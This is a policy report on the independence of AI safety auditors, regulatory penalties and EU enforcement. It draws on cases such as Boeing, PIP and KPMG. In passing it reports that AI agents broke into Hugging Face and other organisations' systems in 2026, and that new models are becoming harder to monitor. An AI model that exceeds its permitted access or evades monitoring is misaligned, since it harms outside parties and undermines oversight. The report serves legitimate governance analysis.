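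Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. In 2016 Boeing made the software much more powerful, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn didn't know about the change. Boeing also didn't tell the agency about an early simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

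A committee of the US House of Representatives later obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who represented the FAA. Of the respondents, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These are perceptions from one company, but they show how delegation can fail even when the employees are competent, because a delegate who learns about a problem may still have good reasons not to report it.

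Commercial flying became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on delegation, so delegation can't be the whole explanation. The agency would also struggle to hire enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. After the crashes, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each company employee who does the delegated work, and banned companies from interfering with that work.

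### PIP and the inspection that came by appointment

An independent checker can also fail by examining the wrong things. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. About 300,000 women worldwide received them.

European law lets manufacturers of medical devices choose the private "notified body" that certifies their products. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German firm, which approved the design and checked the company's quality system. TÜV's inspectors announced their visits in advance, and PIP's founder later told police that he had ordered staff to hide evidence of the unapproved silicone from them. The fraud came to light in 2010, when French government inspectors visited the factory after reports of unusually frequent ruptures.

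Even honest inspectors could have missed the fraud, because they examined procedures and records, which PIP could falsify, on dates PIP could prepare for. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices themselves, unless they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. A certifier could therefore do everything the law clearly required and still miss the fraud.

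The EU changed the rules that year, and notified bodies must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of the product. A manufacturer planning a fraud would still have a good chance of avoiding an unannounced visit in any given year, but it could no longer prepare for every visit.

### How regulators can become dependent

Government inspectors don't have to please a client, but the industry they oversee can still capture them, even without bribes.

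Hiring between regulators and the firms they inspect can weaken a regulator's independence. In 2015, the accounting firm KPMG hired a PCAOB employee who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, another PCAOB employee, who was looking for a job at KPMG, leaked more. The firm used the information to review and improve its work on those audits before inspectors arrived. In 2019, it paid $50 million to settle charges over this and cheating in its internal training exams. Duflo and colleagues had warned that their results might weaken if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with auditors. The KPMG case involved a similar weakness, because surprise inspections work only if the inspectors keep them secret.

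Shared expertise can also weaken regulators' independence, without anyone asking for a favour. Officials who trained in an industry, or who get all their technical advice from it, may come to see its habits as common sense. For example, an official who used to work for a frontier developer might regard ten attempts as normal for a hacking test because former colleagues always ran ten.

The third is dependence on companies for information. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors seem to have accepted management's explanation of a shortfall even though they had access to the bank's records. A public institute that tests AI models only when companies invite it is even less able to disagree with them.

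The Carnegie report on California's law, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, illustrates how small the labour market is. It lists 18 writers and advisers. Three have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state's incident-reporting office, and a fourth works at Transluce, which assesses OpenAI's models. Nothing suggests that any of these positions changed the report's advice. But a state looking for people who understand frontier AI will mostly find people who have worked for a developer, may soon work for one, or assess one.

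A ban on moves between regulators and the companies they supervise would probably backfire, because it would keep many of the people who can recognise a bad test out of government and leave officials more dependent on what companies tell them. A waiting period before officials can join a company they supervised is a better compromise, provided the government pays well enough that good people still take the job.

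*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, nearly all of them in the United States, to examine when governments do the checking themselves. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where failures could badly hurt outsiders, where the risks were uncertain, where a few firms dominated the market, and where verification was costly and involved sensitive information. For radio devices, by contrast, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only check the auditors.

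These conditions all favour a large public role in frontier AI. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that governments take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those requiring access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could do most audits of governance and security under public oversight. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this.

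Their study describes who does the checking in each industry but doesn't measure how well they do it. Civil aviation is one of its examples of heavy public involvement, yet the FAA missed critical safety problems with the 737 MAX. A government can be formally in charge of every stage and still get most of its information from the manufacturer.

### What each case suggests for AI

| Weakness | Example | Closest equivalent in frontier AI | Possible remedy |
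|---|---|---|---|
| The client chooses and pays the auditor | Gujarat | The Illinois audit from 2028 | Assigned auditors, pooled fees, repeat tests |
| The auditor wants other work from the client | Enron | A consulting firm that also sells AI services | Limits on other work |
| The checker's boss works for the company | Boeing | A developer's own risk officers | A protected line to the regulator |
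| The company can prepare for the check | PIP | A review of documents and a model the developer supplies | Surprise tests of the model in use |
| The checker wants a job or continued access | PCAOB and KPMG | Staff moves, voluntary access | Waiting periods, a legal right of access |

If a state assigns auditors and pays them from a common fund, as Gujarat did, it should keep each auditor at the same frontier AI developer for several years, because learning how such a company works takes a long time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors for the same reason.

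Brundage and colleagues list insurers, business customers in high-stakes fields and an industry levy as other possible sources of money. They do not yet favour any of these, because there is little evidence on how well each works, but they want progress away from direct payment by the end of 2026. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. However, an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $2 billion or $200 billion.

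Rules for financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's yearly fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below such a limit. An audit firm that earned equal fees from five frontier developers and had no other clients would get 20% of its income from each.

The limit also fails to address pressure on individual auditors. Enron's fees came to less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but they mattered enormously to the Houston partners who handled the account. Similarly, a limit on a large consulting firm's total income from one developer would do little to protect the independence of staff whose careers depend on that developer. Rules should also cover how the firm pays and promotes the audit team.

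Repeat testing is probably the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to copy. A public institute could rerun a random fifth of the tests behind each audit. If an auditor accepted a hacking test in which the model succeeded in three of ten attempts, the institute could run forty more. In one respect this would be easier than the technicians' job in India, because pollution changes from day to day, while a developer can store an exact copy of a model and the tools it used in the test.

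A developer's risk manager can see more than any outside inspector, and a regulator should want to hear from her. But the Boeing case is an argument against letting such an employee act on the regulator's behalf while the company decides her pay and promotion. At a minimum, she needs a way to contact officials without going through her manager, and protection from retaliation if she does.

An auditor who receives a model from its developer should check that customers are using the same one. Brundage and colleagues consider this part of a sound audit, and also want developers to promise not to train models on the auditor's test questions. An auditor could check a public model by opening an ordinary account under another name and comparing its results with those of the model the developer supplied. To check a model that only employees use, the auditor would need access to the company's own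 systems at times the company didn't choose.

None of these remedies would change much if a bad finding had no consequences. In Gujarat, truthful audits barely affected plants that had little to fear from the regulator.

### Who paid for METR's inquiry

METR shows that an evaluator can refuse a company's money and still depend on that company. METR gets its funding mainly from donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts large amounts of free model usage.

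After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. METR took no payment for the work, according to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but it used roughly $400,000 worth of model access that OpenAI provided free. Stan (2026) adds in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

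METR couldn't use the credits to pay salaries or build up savings, as it could with a fee. They still had value, because METR relied on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. A model related to the one under investigation might also share its blind spots. A government could solve the money problem cheaply by buying the credits itself, and an investigator could have a model from another company repeat part of the analysis.

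Access is the harder problem. OpenAI decided who got it and could redact any non-public information except the broad terms of the arrangement. It also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR acknowledges it depends on good relationships with companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says these considerations affected its judgement calls during editing and redaction, but stands by its conclusions.

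METR made similar admissions about its pilot earlier in the year with four developers. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. METR was slow to contest redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, which a customer or regulator might want.

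This candour makes METR's work more useful because readers can allow for the pressure, but the pressure remains. The Gujarat auditors depended on plants for their fees, whereas METR depends on developers for future access. Paying METR from a central pool would therefore leave most of the problem in place. A legal right of access would do more, because a developer could no longer respond to a harsh report by refusing further access.

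In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it hadn't meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its work has grown since then, but the distinction between an invited investigation and an audit is still useful. An invited investigator can discover a great deal, but a government that treats the investigation as a substitute for an audit expects more than METR has promised.

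### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The researchers in Gujarat studied 473 similar plants, enough to see a suspicious cluster of readings just below the legal limit and measure how a new system changed it. With only about five frontier AI developers, audits would be too few to reveal such a pattern, and assigning auditors to some developers and not others would not make a convincing experiment. A government would therefore have to adopt the reform without knowing how well it works in AI. But officials could read every audit closely, which Gujarat's regulator could not do with about 20,000 plants to monitor.

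The shortage of AI auditors is a bigger obstacle. In the experiment's first year, 42 firms were auditing plants in the sample, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it could use. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that probably only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. They estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20.

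Random assignment does little to protect auditors' independence if only two or three organisations can do the work, since each will soon audit the same developer again. The threat of losing a licence is also weaker, because a regulator can easily do without one of 42 firms, but banning one of three could leave a developer with no qualified auditor. Large accounting and security firms could enlarge the pool, though they would first need to hire or train people who understand frontier models.

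The analogy is weakest on measurement. Everyone in Gujarat agreed on what 150 milligrams per cubic metre meant, and two technicians with the same equipment should get similar readings. But two honest AI auditors could reach quite different results because one was better at drawing out a model's abilities. If a government paid auditors for matching the repeat test, as the experiment did, it might punish an auditor who had found something the official testers missed.

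Some facts are much easier to verify, such as how many attempts a developer ran, whether it left out any results, and whether the model it tested is the one in use. Auditors' pay could be tied to their accuracy on those facts now. When auditors judge how dangerous a model is, they should have to explain any disagreement with the repeat test, but shouldn't lose money just for disagreeing.

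## Penalties, liability and the incentive to comply

An honest audit does little good if a company loses nothing by ignoring it. Fines, lawsuits and lost customers give executives a reason to act on the findings. The prospect of these losses can also influence a decision before any official has noticed a problem, because executives try to predict what breaking a rule would cost.

### When complying pays

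Economists often treat lawbreaking as a comparison of costs, an approach best known from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974). For a company that cares only about money, complying with a rule pays when

*C* < *pF* + *L* + *R*

- *C* is the cost of complying, including the income the company loses while a product waits.
- *p* is the probability that the authorities detect the violation and penalise it.
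- *F* is the penalty.
- *L* is the expected liability, meaning the extra compensation and legal costs the company expects to pay because it broke the rule. It already allows for the chance of winning in court.
- *R* is the expected loss of reputation in money, such as sales to customers who leave. It already allows for the chance that nobody finds out.

The product *pF* is the expected penalty, so a 50% chance of a $1 million fine counts the same as a certain fine of $500,000. The executives estimate every term themselves, so a large fine won't deter a company whose executives think nobody will catch them.

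Executives also care about things other than money, and some would run a safety test that no law required. The condition shows whether the law gives them a financial incentive to comply, and how strong that incentive is. A risk manager who wants to delay a release can more easily win the argument when the right-hand side is large.

### A six-week delay under two laws

As an illustration, suppose a frontier developer with annual revenue of just over $500 million has a new model ready, but has promised in its safety framework to run tests that would take another six weeks. Waiting would postpone about $58 million of revenue. Suppose the company would lose a tenth of that for good and receive the rest later, so that *C* is about $5.8 million. Suppose also that skipping the tests would violate both New York's law and the EU's, that the chance of detection is 50%, that either authority would impose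 its maximum fine, and that a euro is worth a dollar.

New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. The expected fine is $500,000, so skipping the tests leaves the company about $5.3 million better off, before counting liability and damage to its reputation. European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this company, both amounts are about 15 million. The expected fine is 7.5 million, so skipping the tests leaves it about 1.7 million worse off.

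The company has the same risk managers, tests and committees under both laws, so someone who studied only its internal controls couldn't explain why it would wait under one and not the other.

| Chance of detection | Expected fine in New York | Does waiting pay? | Expected fine in the EU | Does waiting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.1 million | No | 1.5 million | No |
| 25% | $0.25 million | No | 3.75 million | No |
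| 50% | $0.5 million | No | 7.5 million | Yes |
| 100% | $1 million | No | 15 million | Yes |

Under the EU rule, waiting becomes less expensive than releasing early once the chance of detection reaches about 38%. Better detection can't make waiting the less expensive choice in New York, because the fine is much smaller than the cost of waiting even if the company is certain to be fined. A careless release might involve a second violation, such as a misleading statement about the skipped tests, for which New York's maximum fine is $3 million. The two fines together would still be less than the $5.8 million cost of waiting.

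The gap between New York's fine and the EU's widens as companies grow. With a 50% chance of detection, New York's expected fine exceeds the cost of a delay only if the delay is under four days for this company, or under an hour for one with $50 billion in revenue. The EU's fine rises with turnover, so the threshold is about 55 days for both companies.

The EU result is fragile, though. If the company lost a fifth of the postponed revenue instead of a tenth, perhaps because a competitor released a similar model first, a 50% chance of the maximum fine would no longer be enough. A 50% chance of a fine would also not be enough if the Commission imposed half the maximum.

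Reputation could also reverse the New York result. The $5.3 million shortfall is only about 1% of the company's yearly revenue, and executives might easily expect a scandal to cost more than that. But a company that sells mainly to customers who don't follow AI safety might expect to lose almost nothing from one.

### What the fines cover

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's text of *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026). The grounds include misleading statements, unreported incidents, failure to publish or follow a framework, and other missing documents, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). New York has the same grounds. Illinois has the same maximum fines as New York, as Davis Wright Tremaine point out, and adds a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file or correct a disclosure statement.

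Legislators in California and New York had considered much larger fines. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis from the California State Assembly (2025). An earlier version of New York's law, in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In the example, a $10 million fine would make waiting the better financial choice once the chance of detection reached 58%.

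A standard rule in economics is that a fine should equal the expected harm divided by the chance of detection. If the company doesn't also have to compensate victims, a fine of that size makes it weigh the harm as though it would suffer it itself. If skipping the tests raises the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one in a thousand, the expected harm is $1 million. With a 50% chance of detection, the fine should then be $2 million, twice New York's maximum for a first violation. For a one-in-a-hundred increase, the fine should be $20 million, more than the EU could charge this company.

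Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably for AI, so legislators can't use the rule to set an exact figure. But it does show that a maximum penalty of $1 million is better suited to missing paperwork than to a serious failure to control a dangerous model.

The European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model only if the violation was intentional or negligent. The grounds include giving officials misleading information and refusing access to a model they want to evaluate. The Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

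Article 99 of the AI Act covers other AI businesses, including companies that only use AI. DATUREX's *Art. 99 AI Act* lists the maximum fines: 7% of turnover or €35 million for banned uses, 3% or €15 million for most other violations, and 1% or €7.5 million for incorrect information. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies. National penalties can also include warnings and other non-monetary measures, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*.

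### The pyramid of sanctions

A regulator also needs to decide what to do before and after a fine. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, argue that it should have a range of sanctions and start with the mildest. In their example, an official tries each of these in turn:

1. persuasion
2. a warning letter
3. a civil fine
4. criminal prosecution
5. a temporary shutdown or suspension of the company's licence
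6. permanent loss of the licence.

An official's options are drawn as a pyramid because most cases are meant to end at the wide base, with persuasion. The official moves up toward harsher measures if the company resists and back down if it cooperates. A company that knows the official can go higher has a reason to settle early, so a severe sanction can work even when officials hardly ever use it.

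A regulator whose only sanction is severe is in a weak position, as America's early bank examiners were. If a regulator can punish a television station only by taking it off the air, the station knows that public outrage would prevent the regulator from doing so over a minor offence.

Gradual escalation also discourages stalling. If the fine doesn't grow while a company resists, the company may gain by negotiating for months, even when the fine is larger than the cost of complying. It loses that advantage if resistance brings more inspections and larger fines.

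Ayres and Braithwaite emphasise that people within a company want different things. A nursing home administrator told researchers that without inspections "we'd have no power with the proprietor." Safety directors at coal mines sometimes took an inspector aside to point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix. A risk manager at an AI company might do the same, but only if there were an inspector with the power to act.

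The evidence for the pyramid is mixed. A study of 96 Australian agencies found that some had enormous powers, such as taking over a bank or stopping production on an oil rig, but almost never used them. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that they can't tell from the data whether these agencies achieved more than others. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, sees strong evidence that adapting the response to the company works better than punishing every violation the same way. Its advice concerns ordinary inspections, in which officials deal with many businesses and can learn from experience. Regulators have often found escalation difficult in practice.

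For frontier AI, the available steps depend on the jurisdiction.

| Step | State frontier laws | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Informal contact only | Regular technical talks |
| Formal warning or agreement | None | Formal talks, which can end in binding commitments |
| Fine | $1 million for a first violation; $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
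| Criminal prosecution | None | None |
| Restriction or withdrawal of a model | None | The Commission can request it |
| Loss of a licence | No licence exists | No licence exists |

Unlike the television regulator, state attorneys general have a penalty they can use without causing outrage, but the fine is too small to worry a large company. The frontier laws give them nothing stronger to use next, though they may have other powers under general state law. The earlier version of New York's law would also have let the attorney general seek a court order to stop a company from violating it, while Section 1427 provides only for fines.

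The EU's arrangement is closer to the pyramid. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, test models, demand safeguards, issue fines and seek a model's withdrawal. The European Commission (2026) calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps the stronger powers for when talks aren't enough. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can also make a developer's promises binding during formal talks.

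Withdrawal of a model, the most severe sanction, is weaker than it looks. It takes the form of a request, and a developer that refuses faces the same maximum fine as for other violations. A very profitable model might earn more than the fine. Withdrawal would also do little about a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

Long negotiations between officials and a few companies also risk regulatory capture. Braithwaite argues that regulation needs a third party, because otherwise companies' money will corrupt it. The EU gives third parties a limited role. Members of the public, employees of AI companies and businesses that build on other companies' models can report suspected violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission still decides whether to impose a fine.

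### Who can sue

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the fines. New York and Illinois also rule out private claims under their acts, while California's act has no explicit bar (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). California does let covered employees sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees.

This makes *p* depend heavily on one office in each state. An attorney general may have many other cases and few lawyers who understand frontier AI, or may not want to sue a large local employer. Allowing private lawsuits would make enforcement depend less on that office, but it would also encourage weak claims from people hoping for a settlement, and companies might respond by writing vaguer frameworks.

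People who suffer harm can still bring an ordinary negligence claim. They generally have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and that they suffered a loss the law recognises.

Suppose the model from the hacking example helps someone shut down a power company's network. A factory that loses a week's production might sue the developer for releasing the model after only ten test attempts. The developer would reply that the attacker caused the blackout, or that the power company had left its software unpatched. New York's act expressly preserves the right to blame someone else. Many American courts refuse compensation for purely financial losses when the defendant did not damage the plaintiff's property. The factory would also have to prove what the developer knew, and most of the evidence would be in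 the developer's files.

A safety framework could help either side in such a case. A judge or jury might see a developer's failure to run the fifty attempts it promised as evidence of carelessness. But if the promise was weak and the developer kept it, its lawyers would present that as evidence of care, much as employers did with their antidiscrimination policies.

*L* depends on all these obstacles. If skipping the tests raised the chance of a $1 billion loss by one in a thousand, and victims had a 20% chance of recovering the full amount, the expected liability would be $200,000. For waiting to make financial sense under New York's law, skipping the tests would have to raise the chance of that loss by about 2.6 percentage points. Dean Ball's proposal to offer protection from lawsuits in exchange for certification would reduce *L* further.

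Liability has a large advantage over the states' fines because the amount owed rises with the harm. But a company can't pay more than it has, so a developer worth $10 billion has little more financial reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster than a $10 billion one.

Poorly designed liability can also punish the more careful company. In the 1990s, American courts held Prodigy, an early online service, liable for defamatory material posted by its users because it moderated what they posted. They did not hold CompuServe, another early service, liable for such material, because it didn't moderate. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) recounts that Congress passed Section 230 partly because it feared that companies would stop moderating.

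AI developers could face a similar incentive. Testing creates records that a victim's lawyer can use, and a developer that runs few tests can claim it didn't know about the danger. Negligence law partly corrects for this, because a court can ask what a reasonable developer would have found out. Courts have had little chance to decide how that standard applies to frontier models, but California's suit against OpenAI over the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face may give them one.

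### The regulator moves first

The compliance condition treats the fine and the chance of detection as fixed. Models from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do, can also treat them as choices. Researchers have published several such models of AI regulation, but none of those discussed here has been tested on data about real companies and regulators.

Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, use a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. When the regulator leads, it chooses rules *w* to minimise

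*H*(*b*(*w*), *w*)

In this simplified notation, *H* is the harm that remains and *b*(*w*) is the company's best response, or the strategy that earns it the most under those rules. The regulator therefore works backwards from how the company would respond. In the six-week example, a company with a 50% chance of being caught would skip the tests if the fine were below about $11.5 million and wait if it were higher. The regulator could then set a larger fine, or spend more on detection and set a smaller one.

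Zhang and colleagues want the regulator to lead in safety-critical and military uses, and for any AI above a chosen level of capability. Companies would lead in ordinary uses such as shopping recommendations, where mistakes do less harm. In practice, frontier developers wrote their safety frameworks first, and the states then based laws on them. This looks more like a game in which companies lead, knowing something about how legislators will respond.

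Zhang and colleagues' model assumes one regulator and one company that always chooses its most profitable response. If two responses are equally profitable, the company is assumed to pick the one the regulator prefers. The model leaves the exact costs and benefits open, so it organises the problem but can't show how large a fine should be.

### Regulators, companies and users

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance*, add users and let everyone's behaviour change over time. Companies choose whether to produce accurate or false information, users choose whether to rely on it, and regulators choose whether to regulate. Nobody calculates the best strategy in advance. Each group gradually shifts towards whatever has been paying better, which a replicator equation describes. For companies, with the paper's symbols changed to avoid confusion,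 it is

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)[*y*(*M* + *D*) + *z*(*B* + *S*) − *K*]

- *x*, *y* and *z* are the shares of companies that produce accurate information, users who rely on AI information and regulators who regulate.
- *M* is what a company earns when users rely on its accurate information, and *D* is the damage to its reputation when they rely on false information.
- *B* is the government's reward for compliance, and *S* is the fine for false information.
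- *K* is the cost of producing accurate information.

The left-hand side is the speed at which accuracy spreads among companies. When the term in square brackets is positive, accuracy has the higher payoff and *x* rises; when it is negative, *x* falls. The factor *x*(1 − *x*) slows the change when nearly all companies already behave alike. The bracketed term closely resembles the compliance condition, with *z* in place of the chance of detection.

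Similar equations describe users and regulators. The good outcome, in which companies are accurate, users rely on them and regulators regulate, is stable if each group would lose by changing course. For companies, *M* + *D* + *B* + *S* must exceed *K*. Users must gain more from accurate information than it costs them to use it, and regulators must gain more from regulating than they spend on it.

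In one set of simulations, accuracy cost a company 10 units, earnings and reputation were worth 3 each, and the reward was 2. With a fine of 2, all 64 starting points led to the same bad result, in which regulators kept regulating but companies produced false information and users ignored it. Raising the fine to 20 led to the good outcome.

Li and colleagues conclude that neither punishment nor market incentives can solve the problem alone, but their equation supports a weaker conclusion. It adds together four benefits to a company, so a large enough fine can make up for a weak reputation effect, as long as users and regulators also have reasons to fulfil their roles. The model also leaves the cost of paying the reward out of the regulator's payoff. It assumes that everyone is equally likely to deal with everyone else, and it covers misinformation, whose effects users can sometimes notice,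 rather than rare catastrophes.

In the basic model in *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), enforcement costs a regulator money, but the regulator receives the same funding whether or not it enforces the rules. Regulators therefore stop enforcing, and companies ignore the rules however severe the punishment is, because they have no chance of being caught.

Alalawi and colleagues find two ways to motivate regulators to enforce the rules. A government can reward regulators for catching unsafe developers, which works if the AI isn't too risky for users. Or users can refuse to trust AI when its regulator has a bad record, which works if enforcement isn't too expensive. The result best fits profit-seeking private regulators and auditors. A public official may enforce a rule out of duty, which the basic model leaves out. Users of frontier models would also struggle to judge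 a regulator that publishes little about its work.

### When a weak rule makes AI less safe

Laufer and colleagues study how a rule for one company can change what another company does. Their game has two kinds of player. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it to a field such as medicine. The moves come in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist, both or neither.
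2. The generalist invests in the model's performance and safety, or stays out of the market.
3. The specialist adds to both, or stays out. It can't reduce what the generalist has already achieved.
4. The product earns revenue, which the two companies share.

A weak minimum safety standard for the specialist can make the final product less safe than it would be with no standard. The generalist knows that the specialist must meet the standard anyway, so it spends less on safety and lets the specialist make up the difference. The specialist then does only what the law requires.

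In the paper's simplest example, the companies share revenue equally, each unit of safety earns one unit of revenue, and a company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. The generalist's half of the revenue from safety is 0.25 and its cost is 0.0625, so its profit is 0.1875.

Suppose the law requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4, which it already exceeded. If the generalist adds nothing, the specialist must add all 0.4. The generalist then receives half the revenue, 0.2, at no cost. This is more than its old profit of 0.1875, so it chooses to add nothing, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. A minimum of 0.6 would raise it, although the specialist would still do all the safety work.

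Rules for both companies can do much better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit from it rises to 0.25. Each company was willing to invest more if it could trust the other to do the same, and the law provides that assurance.

Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this type has some weak rule that backfires, provided that costs rise with the square of investment and both companies would invest in performance and safety without regulation. However, the range of harmful rules can be narrow and the loss of safety small. In their model, a rule that applies only to the generalist never backfires, so the result is a poor argument against the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, which regulate the companies that train the models. It is more relevant to a mild safety rule that covers hospitals or banks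 but not their AI suppliers.

The model assumes that regulators can measure safety as a single quantity and that any company that stays in the market will meet the minimum. The six-week example shows why a company might stay without meeting it. The main analysis also includes only one generalist. If several competed, a hospital could choose a supplier that had invested more in safety, which might prevent the free-riding.

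Laufer and colleagues ran more than 100,000 simulated games for one of their examples, but they used no data on real companies. An empirical test would compare what developers and their customers each spent on safety before and after a rule for the customers took effect.

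## How the European Union and China divide the work

The European Union's AI Act regulates both kinds of company in Laufer and colleagues' game, those that train general-purpose models and those that turn the models into products for a particular field. It also places duties on deployers, the organizations that use the products. For example, a frontier developer might release a model in Europe, and a software company might use it to build a program for scoring loan applicants and sell it to a bank. European law treats the model and the loan program very differently.

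### A general-purpose model in the EU

A developer must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive body, when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's "systemic risks". The risks the Commission lists are help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

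A code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with comments from more than a thousand companies, researchers and other groups. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer that signs the safety chapter promises to write a safety framework and, in most cases, to bring in outside evaluators. It also promises to give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, an unredacted safety report by the time it releases the model, which California doesn't require.

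The developer still chooses its own thresholds, so the EU hasn't taken over the job of setting limits on what these models may do.

Most of the relevant developers have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. In 2025 Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it obeys the act. Signing helps, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that following a code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission only publishes its view on whether the code is adequate.

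If the AI Office reads that the model in the hacking example succeeded in three of ten attempts, it can demand the test records. If those don't show whether the developer has complied, *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the office test the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The office can also test a model to investigate systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific advisers. The Commission can ask for access to the model and its source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests.

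Some of these experts may come from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 specialists whom the Commission appointed in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Panel members can't work for or have a contract with a model provider during their two-year terms, as Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports, and they must declare their interests publicly. The developer therefore neither chooses these evaluators nor decides whether to invite them back. However, nobody has to approve the model before release, so the forty extra attempts might happen only after customers have started using it.

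### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Euractiv reports in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most advanced models received extra questions about their systemic-risk duties.

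In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission has also sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about incidents in which their AI agents got into other organisations' systems. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which makes accidents during a developer's own tests hard to classify.

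By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, how they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

A formal request is stronger than an invitation because a company can be fined for a misleading answer, but the answers still come from the company. Uuk describes an open letter in which three policy groups, supported by researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complain that the act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines.

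The criticism is fair, although three months is a short time to judge a new regulator. The AI Office has the legal right to check a developer's claims, but it is less clear whether it has enough people. The July amendments call on the Commission to give the office enough permanent technical staff, without specifying a number or a budget.

### A loan-scoring program in the EU

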